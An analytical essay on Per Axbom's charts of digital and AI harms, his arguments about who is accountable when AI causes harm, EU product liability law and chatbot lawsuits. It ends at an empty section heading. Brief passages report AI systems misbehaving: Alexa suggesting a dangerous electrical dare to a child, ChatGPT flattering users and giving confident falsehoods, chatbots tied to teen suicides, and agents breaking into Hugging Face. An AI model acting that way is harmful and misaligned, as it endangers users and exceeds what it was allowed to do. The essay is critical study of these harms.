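# Per Axbom's catalog of AI harms and his views on digital ethics

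## From web design to a chart of digital harms, up to 2021

Per Axbom is a Swedish communication theorist and digital designer, born in Liberia, who advises organisations on the harm that digital products can do. He sets out most of his views in two charts. *The Elements of Digital Ethics* (2021) lists 32 harms, and causes of harm, in digital services of every kind, and a second chart from 2023 does the same for artificial intelligence (AI) in 18 entries. People use the charts mainly to start conversations. A team that has never discussed whom its product might hurt often doesn't know where to begin, and a single page of named problems helps with that.

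Axbom defines digital ethics as applied ethics for people who make digital products and services, with the aim of removing or reducing the harm their work causes. Up to 2021, his material is mostly about websites, apps, school platforms and automated decisions. Language models and existential risk become prominent in his later writing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have learned from huge quantities of text to predict which words come next. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

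### Career

Axbom studied media and communication science in Jönköping in the early 1990s and has worked with the web since the mid-1990s. Much of his later work was in healthcare. According to his CV, he led the user experience (UX) design of Sweden's first national platform for online cognitive behavioural therapy from 2013 to 2017, then worked until 2022 on national health services that included a chatbot and home testing for Covid-19. All of this work involved accessibility, which means making services usable for people with disabilities. He also teaches a course called Ethics in design at Nackademin, a vocational college. Since 2011 he and James Royal-Lawson have hosted UX Podcast, which has passed 300 episodes and has covered AI in later years.

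Axbom came to ethics as a practitioner, and this shows in what he considers useful. His essay on applied ethics describes virtue ethics, rule-based ethics and consequentialism but doesn't tell others which to choose. He thinks a product team with a tight budget can do without an agreed moral theory if it has time for ethical reasoning in its ordinary work and enough examples of things going wrong to see why that time is worthwhile.

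### Digital compassion

Axbom (2019), in *Digital compassion*, complains that makers of digital services rarely measure how their services affect wellbeing. The book is a handbook for people who order or build such services. He uses the title phrase to mean designing with care for everyone a service affects, including people who never chose to use it. On the book's website, he criticises organisations for being more willing to argue that they meant well than to admit their part in a harm.

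Most of the book describes methods. The Swedish edition, *Digital omtanke*, has chapters on desirable friction, the neglected story, an "inclusive panda" and how to value impact. Slides from a workshop Axbom ran in February 2019, *Mostly Harmless at WIAD Zürich 2019*, cover the same topics with examples. Designers like to map the story in which their product succeeds. In one example, a 36-year-old developer with social anxiety tries an AI therapist, does the exposure exercises and makes a friend. Axbom has designers map another story about the same product, in which an eight-year-old with abusive parents confides in the AI therapist and never gets help. He uses "friction" to mean a deliberate obstacle that makes people stop and think. One booking system he describes had a five-character password that new users could learn only by watching a film about the code of conduct, which revealed one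 character every thirty seconds.

Axbom's panda diagram shows who gets hurt by a service. The head represents everyone who uses the service, and the snout represents the people the team is consciously designing for. One ear represents people who could have benefited but whom the team left out. The other represents people the team does not want as users because they might come to harm or do harm. Both ears overlap the head because some of these people use the service anyway. The nose, inside the snout, represents members of the target group who end up worse off despite everybody's efforts.

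Once a team knows who might be hurt, it has to decide which harm to deal with first. For this the book has a framework that Axbom based on tools from the Impact Management Project, an initiative on measuring the social effects of organisations. In *Digital Compassion: A Human Act*, a post from November 2019, Axbom gives it as four questions:

- How severe is the impact?
- How much do we contribute to it, compared with having done nothing?
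- How neglected or vulnerable are the people affected?
- How likely is it to happen?

His example of a dating app shows how the questions work. Some apps display how far away other users are, but not in which direction. Even without the direction, a person who reads off the distance from three different places can draw three circles on a map and find the target where they cross. In a country that punishes homosexuality, the impact can be prison or death. The app's makers contribute nearly all of this harm, because the method depends on the distance display. The people at risk already have little protection, and Axbom cites reports of police in Egypt using dating apps to entrap men. The feature does badly on all four questions, although it works exactly as its designers intended and most users probably like it.

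The cases in the post are rarely so clear-cut, and Axbom gives no rule for combining the four answers when they conflict. A group estimates the answers together, ideally with people who have lived through something similar, and revises them as it learns more.

*A Human Act* also explains why he thinks such things keep happening. He opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly reported that a computer's warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. He then turns to the IBM punch cards that Nazi officials used to sort camp prisoners into numbered categories. Both cases concern whether people have the courage to question a machine. He also makes a more practical point about the methods designers use every day. In the "double diamond", a standard design process, a team first researches people's needs widely and then narrows down to the needs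 that most people share. Anyone at the margins of the research drops out at that step, and the industry calls these people edge cases. Axbom would judge an edge case by the harm done to the person, however rare the case is.

That principle is slightly at odds with the fourth question, which reintroduces rarity as one factor among several. Axbom supports his argument about method with examples, which show that the usual design processes let harm through. The post includes no comparison with teams that used his method, so it doesn't show whether they would cause less harm.

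### The argument from medical ethics

Axbom best explains why designers should think like doctors in a talk, *First, design no harm*. Axbom's *Speaker Portfolio* dates it to the UX Copenhagen conference in March 2020. The handbook was out by June 2019, so it took nothing from the talk. The talk drew on the handbook, since it grew out of a blog post that already recommends the handbook's framework.

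That post was a reply to Tim Brown, chief executive of the design firm IDEO, who had said on stage that if designers swore to do no harm, they "would likely never do anything new". Axbom answers that physicians have had such oaths for more than two thousand years and have still invented many things. Every treatment carries risk, and withholding treatment can be as wrong as giving a bad one. Medical ethics requires that the person who bears the risk understands it and agrees to it. The designer Joe Lanman raised a harder objection, that in a complex capitalist society most things cause some harm somewhere. Axbom grants this. He argues that just as researchers test medicines for side effects and doctors tell patients about them, designers should publish the bad outcomes they foresee, with an estimate of how likely each one is.

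This seems right as a reply to Brown. The comparison with prescribing is weaker, because a patient is in the room and can say no. In Axbom's own example of an electric scooter parked on a pavement, the wheelchair user who has to get round it never agreed to anything. In the talk *First, design no harm*, Axbom acknowledges that designers are often many steps removed from the people they affect, and says that this adds to their responsibility. The closest he comes to consent is proposing a review board of people from different backgrounds, modelled on those in medicine, to help find the risks and explain them to the people who would bear them.

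In the talk, Axbom also disputes a common reassurance in business, that customers will leave a company that treats them badly. He draws on research into why people stay in abusive relationships. They think the treatment is normal, blame themselves, or hope it will improve. They have also built a life together, which online means years of photographs and contacts. Leaving can be hard too, as with a subscription that takes one click to start but is difficult to cancel. If he is right, a stable customer base is poor evidence that nobody is being hurt, and a company has to look for harm itself. He offers designers a mild question for raising this at work: if we found out that our product was harming a group of people, what do we have in place to act on it?

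### The 2021 chart

The chart provides terms for such a search. *How to Build the Good and Responsible Thing* (Axbom, 2022) shows version 1.0, dated 1 March 2021. Parts of it are older. The 2019 Zürich slides had a short list of ways people get hurt online, and one item, "naive recklessness" with personal data, went into the chart under the same name. Another item, "conflict negligence", was about platform owners who ignore users harming each other. Axbom later used almost the same definition for "rampant harassment" in the chart.

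| Section | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 8 | The companies and public bodies that make digital services |
| Machine | 4 | Qualities of automated systems that make harm worse |
| Society | 5 | Effects on values, opportunity and safety at large |
| Human | 6 | Direct effects on people's wellbeing |
| Supervision | 5 | Why states find digital services hard to control |
| Environment | 4 | Harm that arises around the making of a service, which makers tend to treat as secondary |

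Under Organisation, "lack of ethical ownership" means that nobody in a company has the explicit job of looking after ethics, so that any effort is haphazard and easily neglected. "Digital gaslighting" is the self-blame from the Copenhagen talk seen from the company's side: it knows more than its users do, and can lead them to think the harm was their own fault. The Machine section includes "invisible decision-making", where code passes through so many hands, with such poor documentation, that even its owners may lose track of how it decides. (In May 2022 Axbom took out a line here about algorithms progressing autonomously, because it could mislead readers about accountability.)

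The Society section includes the "rule of quantity", the habit of scoring everything from exercise to friendships, usually because it is possible rather than because anybody needs the number. In the Human section, "abuse enablement" refers to smart locks, lights and cameras that a violent partner can use against the person they live with. "Biometric abuse" concerns data such as fingerprints, which a person cannot replace after a leak. "Geographic resistance", under Supervision, is the mismatch between laws limited by borders and services that cross them. The Environment section includes "worker endangerment", which covers low-paid moderators who sift through hate speech and violent images so that other people do not see them. It also includes "supply chain neglect", for which Axbom's example is cobalt for batteries, often mined in conditions he compares to slavery.

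The entries are different kinds of things. Harassment is a harm, a lack of ethical ownership is a cause of harm, and a weak law is a reason harm continues. The list therefore does not contain 32 separate harms, and one bad case may fall under half a dozen headings. Axbom drew the list from years of reading, teaching and conversation, and he gives no criteria for including an entry.

Axbom says the chart is often criticized for framing every element negatively and for having no stated aspiration by which to call anything good or bad. He replies that the elements mark places where journalists, experts and people in the industry have raised real concerns. He intends the chart to start a discussion, and he leaves the choice of moral theory or evaluation method to whoever is using it. That is a fair reply for a conversation piece. But Axbom also recommends the chart as a reference for risk assessment,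 where the lack of a stated aspiration matters more, because an element's name doesn't show how bad a problem is or whether to fix it before another. A team would also need something like the four questions from *A Human Act*.

### Working with combinations

Thirty-two elements can overwhelm a group, so Axbom suggests that each working group pick three or four, each from a different section, and discuss what examples of harm the combination brings to mind. His example combines unaccountability from Organisation, psycho-engineering from Machine, the attention economy from Society and regulation defects from Supervision. He says these can together lead to conversations about addiction, mental health and lack of sleep.

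He leaves the steps in between to the group. For a video app, they might go roughly as follows. In an attention economy, the app earns more the longer people watch, so its owners gain when viewers go to bed late. Psycho-engineering, the use of data about people's biology and behaviour to predict and change what they do, gives the owners a way to keep a particular viewer watching at one in the morning. Lawmakers tend to write rules for one technology at a time and fall behind, so quite possibly no rule covers the practice. And because there are few ways to hold makers accountable, nobody has to answer for the viewer's exhaustion the next day. Without any one of these four factors, the case would be different. For example, the owners of an app that earned nothing from attention could hold the same data but have little reason to use it this way.

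Looking at one element at a time would tend to miss this, because each supplies only a motive, a means, or the absence of a check. Taking one element per section allows 2,918 different sets of three and 11,248 sets of four. A workshop will get through only a handful, so a group that finds nothing alarming in its set has learned little about whether a product is safe. Axbom also suggests starting with services that people in the room use every day and picking out the elements that apply, including the less obvious ones. That seems better for a team with an actual product to assess.

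### Evidence of use

The fullest outside account of the chart in use is Christina Hendricks's *Elements of Digital Ethics by Per Axbom (Ed Tech Ethics Part 3)*, a post on a University of British Columbia blog. Hendricks goes through the sections and asks what each would mean for a university that buys learning software. She notes that some tools need more bandwidth than some students have, and that vendors who market directly to lecturers and students encourage technosolutionism, the belief that any problem calls for a digital fix. Software that helps a class communicate also helps its members harass one another, so she says the institution needs a policy on harassment. She applies worker endangerment to the university's support staff, who may have to install and maintain tools that they believe do harm.

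Hendricks also suggests adding damage to mental health and relationships from the attention economy, and damage to the body from the postures that devices require. She likes the chart's breadth but worries that such a long list can leave people wondering what any individual could do. She had set out to help write principles for choosing learning technology. After reading Axbom and others, she still wanted the principles but thought them "just one small piece", alongside questions about who makes the decisions, who is left out of them and how people can report harm.

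So the chart helped to widen one reader's idea of the job. She does not describe a purchase that went differently because of it. Nobody seems to have published a study measuring the chart's effect on design decisions, for instance by comparing what teams build with and without it. Kim Goodwin, an author on design, similarly praised the handbook for giving teams "essential questions" to frame their conversations. Both women describe better discussions, which Axbom says are also the chart's purpose.

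## Who is responsible when software causes harm: his essays of 2022 and 2023

In the 2021 chart, Axbom complained that few mechanisms hold the makers of digital products to account, and that machines make "perfect scapegoats" when something goes wrong. A year later, a reader pointed out that the chart's wording helped turn machines into scapegoats.

### The correction of May 2022

In his entry on invisible decision-making, Axbom had written that the more autonomously algorithms progress, the less people understand them. He argued about this wording on the social network Mastodon with a reader who uses the name Shamar. Shamar held that being autonomous means choosing the rules you follow, which software cannot do. Given the same input and the same internal state, a program always produces the same output. Shamar thought that if it costs too much to work out in advance what a program will do,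 the company should not use it, and that the cost does not excuse the company from responsibility.

Axbom agreed about autonomy but found "progress" harder to give up. He imagined a bot that adapts to its conversations on Mastodon. Its creator dies, nobody else has the code, and five years later it converses much better than on its first day. Shamar said this was not progress, because the programmer had only spread the programming over five years and could have made the same bot by collecting the same conversations beforehand. Shamar also brought up Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist slurs from people on Twitter in 2016, and asked whether that was progress too.

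In *Faux-tonomy*, Axbom accepts the criticism and gives two reasons for changing his vocabulary. Words like "autonomous" sustain the illusion of thinking machines, which he says we are not close to building. They also give makers an excuse, because if lawmakers and the public believe that software has free will, they will tend not to blame its makers when it hurts someone, and will press less hard for accountability. He proposes "faux-tonomy" for the false appearance that software acts of its own free will, and says he will write "simulated learning" where others write "learning".

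Axbom kept the entry itself. In a Twitter thread on the correction, he says his point still stands because it concerns a lack of control over algorithms, and he cites a leaked document in which Facebook engineers admitted they could not adequately control or explain how their systems used data. That seems right, since a company can lose track of its software without the software having a will, and the failure is still the company's. The second of his two reasons is weaker because it is a claim about how wording affects blame, and he cites no study of that.

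### "AI responsibility in a hyped-up world"

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Axbom (2023) extended the argument from words to products in an essay, *AI responsibility in a hyped-up world*. He starts with the term "AI". Academics adopted it in 1956 for the attempt to build a machine that completely simulates human intelligence. Companies now apply it to almost any program that uses a lot of data to make predictions or recommendations. The term helps sales because it reminds customers of science fiction, and it's vague enough that a seller can escape liability.

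Axbom tends to agree with the linguist Emily Bender that there are better names for AI. He recommends Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences (SALAMI), a name from Stefano Quintarelli, a former Italian member of parliament. People who wonder whether AI will develop feelings can then ask themselves whether they could fall in love with a SALAMI. Axbom hasn't managed to switch, and in July 2023 he conceded that it is hard to discuss the problem without using the industry's language.

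Axbom then discusses how chatbots present themselves. Someone at Microsoft decided that Bing's chatbot should use emoji throughout its replies. ChatGPT gave wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones, apologised when a user objected, and then often gave another wrong answer. Axbom insists that all of this is company policy. He writes that OpenAI wants the user to form an emotional connection to an object, and that the show of remorse is part of the design. In his June 2023 AI chart, he named the practice "deception by design".

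"Decision" is slightly imprecise here. Developers train a chatbot on example texts and on people's ratings of its answers, so nobody writes its manner line by line. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, which the company said it had not intended, and withdrew it within days. Makers may not choose every apology, but they do choose which version to release and how long to keep it running, which is enough for Axbom's argument.

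He then describes what he sees as ways to avoid liability. One is to leave a product's purpose undefined. When Google employees asked why their chatbot Bard, which was bad at facts, should be used for search, a product manager answered that Bard was "not search" and worked best as a "collaborative AI service". Axbom argues that nobody can show a tool failed if the company never states what it is for. Another way is to label a product "beta", warning customers that it is unfinished and that they use it at their own risk. Google kept that label on Gmail for five years. Axbom adds that ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so someone harmed by an answer may be unable to reproduce it.

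His main case is from December 2021, when a bored ten-year-old girl and her mother asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for challenges. Alexa suggested pushing a plug halfway into a socket and holding a coin against one of the live prongs. The software had found this challenge on the web and did not evaluate it. The mother shouted "No, Alexa!" and nobody was hurt. Amazon said it would fix the problem, and nothing further happened. Axbom contrasts this with IKEA, which recalls stuffed toys because a child might choke on the eyes, and with carmakers who recall cars over a couple of loose screws, often before anyone is injured.

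Amazon's fix may have been better than a recall, because the company can change every Alexa at once, while IKEA has to ask parents to bring toys back. But the public had no way to check Amazon's fix. Axbom's essay also shows that the law covered more than he suggests. He cites a letter in which the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies that they must know the foreseeable risks of an AI product before release, and cannot blame a supplier or claim that the technology is a "black box".

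### Blaming the tool, and blaming the user

The first entry in the AI chart is "accountability projection", Axbom's term for how makers and deployers of AI evade responsibility by shifting blame for harm onto the tool itself. He borrows "projection" from psychology, where it means attributing one's own failings to somebody else. He gives the example of a washing machine that shrinks all your clothes, and a manufacturer who escapes accountability by saying that it has "a mind of its own". He made the same excuse for a hammer on a satirical poster that month (Axbom, 2023). He also rejects the reply that humans make mistakes too, because it treats the machine as though it had no connection with the people who built it.

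Axbom says his term is very similar to "moral outsourcing", which the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined in a 2018 talk. In Signal's 2023 interview *Human intelligence at the core*, Chowdhury defines it as companies intentionally talking about AI as if it were alive in order to push responsibility for decisions onto "this alleged machine". She recalls engineers saying they didn't really know what their own facial recognition system did, because it was making the decisions. She calls that untrue, since people had programmed it to optimise for certain outcomes.

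The two terms differ mainly in emphasis. Chowdhury's describes a deliberate tactic, while Axbom's can also cover makers who believe their own excuse. Chowdhury also compares AI to a car that hits a wall, which is the fault of whoever built it or was driving. Axbom says less about drivers because he is arguing against people who blame the user rather than the maker. On the 2026 podcast Future Around & Find Out, Chowdhury applied the idea to layoffs and denials of medical cover, for which she says people are to blame because "AI isn't doing anything".

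Companies can also evade responsibility while describing their product accurately. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, cite the line under ChatGPT that tells people to check important information, and Character.ai's reminder that its companion is not a real person. Such reminders are the opposite of deception by design, but they leave the user to deal with the consequences. Better vocabulary would therefore not be enough to make companies accountable. Axbom's older term "digital gaslighting", for companies that let users think a harm was their own fault, fits these cases better than "accountability projection".

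### A design remedy

Axbom's advice to people who build such tools is a diagram from May 2023, the "Communication Model for AI-Powered Chatbots", which he renamed in 2025. It shows one exchange from left to right. An "operator", his word for the human in control, arrives with certain expectations and abilities and tries to put an intent into words. The program calculates a probable response, using patterns from the material in its "information store", and displays it in the way the manufacturer has chosen. The operator interprets the response, then either adjusts the question or acts on the answer. Each step includes questions for the design team, such as how to help people phrase what they want and how to show them which parts of an answer are doubtful.

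One of his examples shows why the steps matter together. European writers long attributed Greek origins to art from what is now Nigeria. More texts repeat the mistake than correct it, so a program that goes by frequency is likely to repeat it too, in fluent prose that gives the reader no reason to doubt it. Designers could show how well the answer fits the underlying statistics, or ask the reader for more information. Axbom says they rarely do, because manufacturers who want people to forget they are using a machine hide everything that would remind them of it. He is happier with speech recognition, where speakers can see at once whether the text matches what they said.

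He offers the model as support for "compassionate solutions", and its last questions, about how an answer can help and how it can hurt, come directly from digital compassion. But he places those questions outside the model itself, which is about the operator. If a recruiter uses a chatbot to sort job applications, a team that followed the diagram might make the chatbot much clearer for the recruiter without making it any fairer to the applicants, who never use it. Teams that use the model also need the panda from his handbook.

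Axbom discussed trust at more length that same month, when he and James Royal-Lawson interviewed Carol Smith, who studies human-machine interaction at Carnegie Mellon University. In the episode, UX Podcast's *Building trust in AI*, Axbom calls ChatGPT "the perfect example of how not to build it", because it does nothing to limit people's expectations and they trust it too much. He has also seen the opposite problem in healthcare, where staff stop trusting a system once it has done the wrong thing. He doesn't dare use his own cruise control in heavy rain or snow, because the car has never indicated when it might fail. He thinks makers who are open about the harm a system can do and the decisions behind it can then take responsibility for those decisions.

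Smith's idea of "calibrated trust" in the episode is that people have enough evidence of what a system can and cannot do to trust it neither too much nor too little. She also says that nobody can build a system that harms no one, and Axbom agrees. AI systems drift, she says, so people have to keep monitoring them after release. She mentions studies in which people trusted a system less when it showed them more about itself. She doubts the findings, but less trust would be an improvement for a tool that invents references.

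### What makers cannot foresee

The main philosophical objection to Axbom's position starts from drift. Andreas Matthias set it out in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for what they could control and foresee. But when a system keeps learning from its surroundings, neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do later. If it does harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. Axbom's imaginary bot with the dead creator is very nearly Matthias's case. Porter, Ryan and colleagues describe a further difficulty, the problem of "many hands", which is that so many people influence an AI system that it is hard to trace a result to any one of them.

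Shamar answered that releasing software you can't predict is itself a choice. That argument works well when the maker could foresee the kind of harm, if not the particular instance. Even without having heard of the coin challenge, people at Amazon could have realised that the web contains dangerous dares and that children talk to Alexa. The argument works less well for kinds of harm that nobody had thought of.

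Lawyers have another answer that doesn't depend on foresight. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for the damage a defective product causes even if it took every care. The manufacturer earns money from the product and can insure itself or raise the price, so it is better placed than the victim to bear the loss. This determines who pays without showing that anyone acted wrongly, so someone who shares Matthias's worry about blame could accept strict liability and still think the moral gap is there. Axbom wants makers to accept moral responsibility as well as liability, so he still needs something like Shamar's argument for the moral part.

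### How far the law has moved

The washing machine will soon be a fairly good legal analogy in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, replaces rules from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains the change for small businesses. Lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product, but it now counts as one whether it runs on a laptop, inside a device or in the cloud. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, and they can be liable for faulty updates and for missing security updates while the software remains under their control. Free, open-source software developed outside any business is exempt. Germany published its new law in October, while Austria had no government bill before parliament as of 4 December.

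The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a learning system that can develop unexpected behaviour should stay liable when that behaviour does harm. Foresight still matters, because courts consider reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* also lists an exemption, which member states may remove, for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A maker can't rely on its own ignorance, because the test is what anyone could have known. This defence would be hard to use for a chatbot that invents facts or gives dangerous advice, since both problems are well known, but it might succeed for a new kind of failure.

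The directive also partly addresses Axbom's worry about answers that nobody can reproduce. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists duties on companies to disclose evidence and rules that let courts presume a defect. But the claimant must still have suffered a kind of harm the directive covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The mother and daughter in the Alexa case could claim nothing because nobody was hurt. The directive also doesn't provide for the recalls Axbom wanted, which are handled by safety regulators.

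Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament asked for it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, made a comparison that fits Axbom's views, saying that when a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook.

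Axbom asked in March 2023 whether a chatbot might encourage someone to harm themselves. In the United States, the question of responsibility has come up in lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.ai and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.ai chatbot, killed himself. The companies argued that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground and allowed claims about defects in the app's design to proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible.

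Axbom (2025) calls the free-speech defence "a very clear demonstration of accountability projection". It is not a clear example, because the defence was that the law protects such output whoever is behind it, not that the chatbot had a mind of its own. He also calls Character.ai a Google company, but it was a separate firm whose technology Google had licensed and whose founders Google had hired. OpenAI made a different argument after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued it over ChatGPT's part in his suicide. In a court filing that November, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to the boy's misuse of the product. This is the shift of responsibility to the user that Maitra and colleagues describe.

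### Chatbots and loneliness

Axbom wrote in both the March essay and the AI chart that we know very little about the long-term effects on people of regular contact with a machine that seems alive. That was fair in 2023. The best evidence since then is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a four-week randomised trial of 981 adults by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or whatever the participant liked). The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

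People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The conditions they did assign had modest, mixed effects. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones but tended to lower dependence. Voice at first looked better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice.

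That last result is awkward for Axbom, who would presumably expect the more expressive voice to do more damage. It doesn't refute him, because every group used a chatbot that talks like a person. The trial was also too short, at four weeks, to show long-term effects. It gives reason to worry about heavy users, but doesn't show how much of the harm, if any, comes from the humanlike design. Loneliness alone would also not support a claim under the new European rules, which cover psychological harm only when it is medically recognised.

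### What has become of his claims about capability

Axbom made several claims in these years about what the technology can do, and some no longer hold. In 2022 he wrote that software "can not learn what it was not programmed to learn". In March 2023 he compared calling such products AI to marketing an abacus as Deep Thought, the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that calculates the answer to everything. In the communication model he wrote that nothing in a language model's computation actively checks for truth.

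On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

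The abacus comparison is plainly wrong now. Nobody programmed Claude with that proof, so the 2022 statement is true only if "programmed" includes general training, in which case it rules out very little. The remark about truth still applies to a chatbot whose answers are not checked, but developers can now connect a model to a program that checks them, at least in mathematics. Axbom accurately described the ChatGPT of early 2023, with its invented references and confident errors. His claims that software does not think or want anything are different, because even a difficult proof doesn't show whether the system that found it wanted to find it.

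Axbom tended to mix two arguments. The first was that machines cannot be responsible because they are simple things that follow instructions, which gets weaker as machines become more capable. The second was that companies choose what to build, how to present it and when to release it. The proof doesn't weaken this second argument, but it may even widen the responsibility gap, since people who build a system that can outdo them at mathematics will have more trouble predicting what else it does. OpenAI could say it had this trouble with the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. But it was also running those agents, and whether it should pay for what it failed to predict depends on how a society wants to share such risks.

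## The chart of AI harms, from 2023 to the card decks of 2026

On 2 June 2023, Axbom (2023) announced a chart of 18 AI harms, including accountability projection and deception by design. He reasoned that people cause all of these harms and can therefore control them, and that every team that builds or uses AI needs a plan for several kinds. The current version, Axbom's *The Elements of AI Ethics* (2023), is dated 22 June and keeps the six sections of the 2021 chart. A separate box, which he doesn't count among the 18, contains "It will kill us all!", labelled as an imagined harm.

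| Section | Element | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Accountability projection | Makers and deployers blame the tool for harm |
| | Monoculture | A small part of humanity makes AI and writes most of what it learns from |
| | Deception by design | Software seems to think, feel or regret |
| | Power concentration | A few people decide, and put their own needs first |
| | Fearmongering sentience claims | Talk of an AI takeover distracts from present harm |
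| Machine | Acceleration of bias and prejudice | Output repeats prejudices in the training data |
| | Invisible decision-making | People can't tell how a system decides, sometimes even if they own it |
| Society | Values detachment | People hand over their judgement along with a task |
| | Acceleration of misinformation | False text costs almost nothing to produce |
| Human | Acceleration of fraud and deepfakes | Imitated voices, faces and prose help swindlers |
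| | Acceleration of injustice | Biased scores affect jobs, housing, welfare and court rulings |
| | Content moderator trauma | Workers look at violent material so that users don't have to |
| | Data and privacy breaches | Personal data leaks through training and careless use |
| | Instigation of self-harm and violence | Chatbots encourage people to hurt themselves or others |
| Supervision | Obscured data theft | Companies train AI on people's work without asking |
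| | Regulatory avoidance | Companies overstep so often, and so secretly, that oversight fails |
| Environment | Supply chain neglect | Hardware depends on exploited workers |
| | Carbon costs | Training and running AI takes a lot of energy |

### How the harms come about

The harm from monoculture comes through the training text. According to figures Axbom cites, only 7% of the world's nearly 7,000 languages appear in online material, and 12 languages account for 98% of web pages. A model trained on the web has few examples of the other languages to learn from and makes more mistakes in them.

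The elements on bias and injustice cover two stages of one process. Suppose an employer wants software to rank job applicants. The developer trains it on records of past staff and counts those who stayed longest as successes. People who lived near the office tended to stay, so the program gives nearby addresses a higher score. If housing in the city is segregated and the office is in a mostly white district, applicants of colour will score lower, even though the program has no data on race. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* (2025) lists filtering by distance from work among practices that are typically legal but unfair. On Axbom's chart, the skewed score belongs to the Machine section and the lost job to the Human section. This separation is useful because the developer can remove addresses from the data, while the employer can stop letting the score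 decide who gets an interview.

Content moderator trauma also starts with model training. To build a filter that recognises descriptions of torture or child abuse, a developer needs many examples that people have read and labelled. Axbom cites *Time* magazine's January 2023 investigation into workers in Kenya who did this for ChatGPT through a contractor, for about two dollars an hour or less. The work has since broadened. *Locating Risk* (2025) reports a growing reliance on crowdworkers, who pick up short jobs on online platforms, for tasks such as simulating harmful behaviour and rating a model's answers in emotionally charged settings. They get little context and hardly any training. The platforms typically don't disclose which tasks they host, so nobody knows how many people do this work. Axbom's element still applies, though "moderator" is now too narrow a word for these workers.

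Values detachment is the most speculative element. Axbom argues that people who let a machine decide may also give up the reasoning and rumination that preceded the decision, which may have mattered more than the decision itself. He cites no case, but some evidence has since appeared for a related loss of skill. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed too, and spotting growths is a skill rather than a value. But it suggests how people who delegate a task could lose something without noticing.

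Obscured data theft depends on secrecy, since artists can't object to uses of their work that they never hear about. Axbom noted in 2023 that several lawsuits were challenging the usual defence that a model takes inspiration from works without storing them. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. But the same month, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and that this counted as copying. In the United States, a judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its library of pirated copies was not, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. "Theft" therefore fits the pirated library but is too strong a name for the whole practice.

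### What changed from the 2021 chart

Four elements keep their names: monoculture, power concentration, invisible decision-making and supply chain neglect. Axbom reuses most of their old text. The entry on supply chains is the same except for a link to *Anatomy of an AI System*, Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's map of the labour and materials behind an Amazon Echo.

He also recast "unaccountability" as accountability projection, which concerns what companies do to avoid blame more than the lack of ways to hold them accountable. He split "algorithmic injustice" into the two elements on bias and injustice. "Worker endangerment" became content moderator trauma and moved from Environment to Human, so he no longer treats the workers' suffering as a side issue of production. Misinformation, deepfakes, self-harm and data theft became elements for the first time.

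The 2021 entry, "Ecological neglect", mentioned data centres that displace land and communities. Its replacement, carbon costs, covers only energy and emissions, so it leaves out a town's objections to a data centre's noise or water use.

The AI chart omits more than a dozen elements of the original, including ethicswashing, technosolutionism, unequal access, the attention economy and biometric abuse. Axbom says the original harms are all still relevant and that the second chart is a focused overview. A team that works only from the AI chart may not realise that the omitted harms still matter. Ethicswashing in particular seems an odd omission, since AI companies publish so many statements of principle.

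### "If a hammer was like AI"

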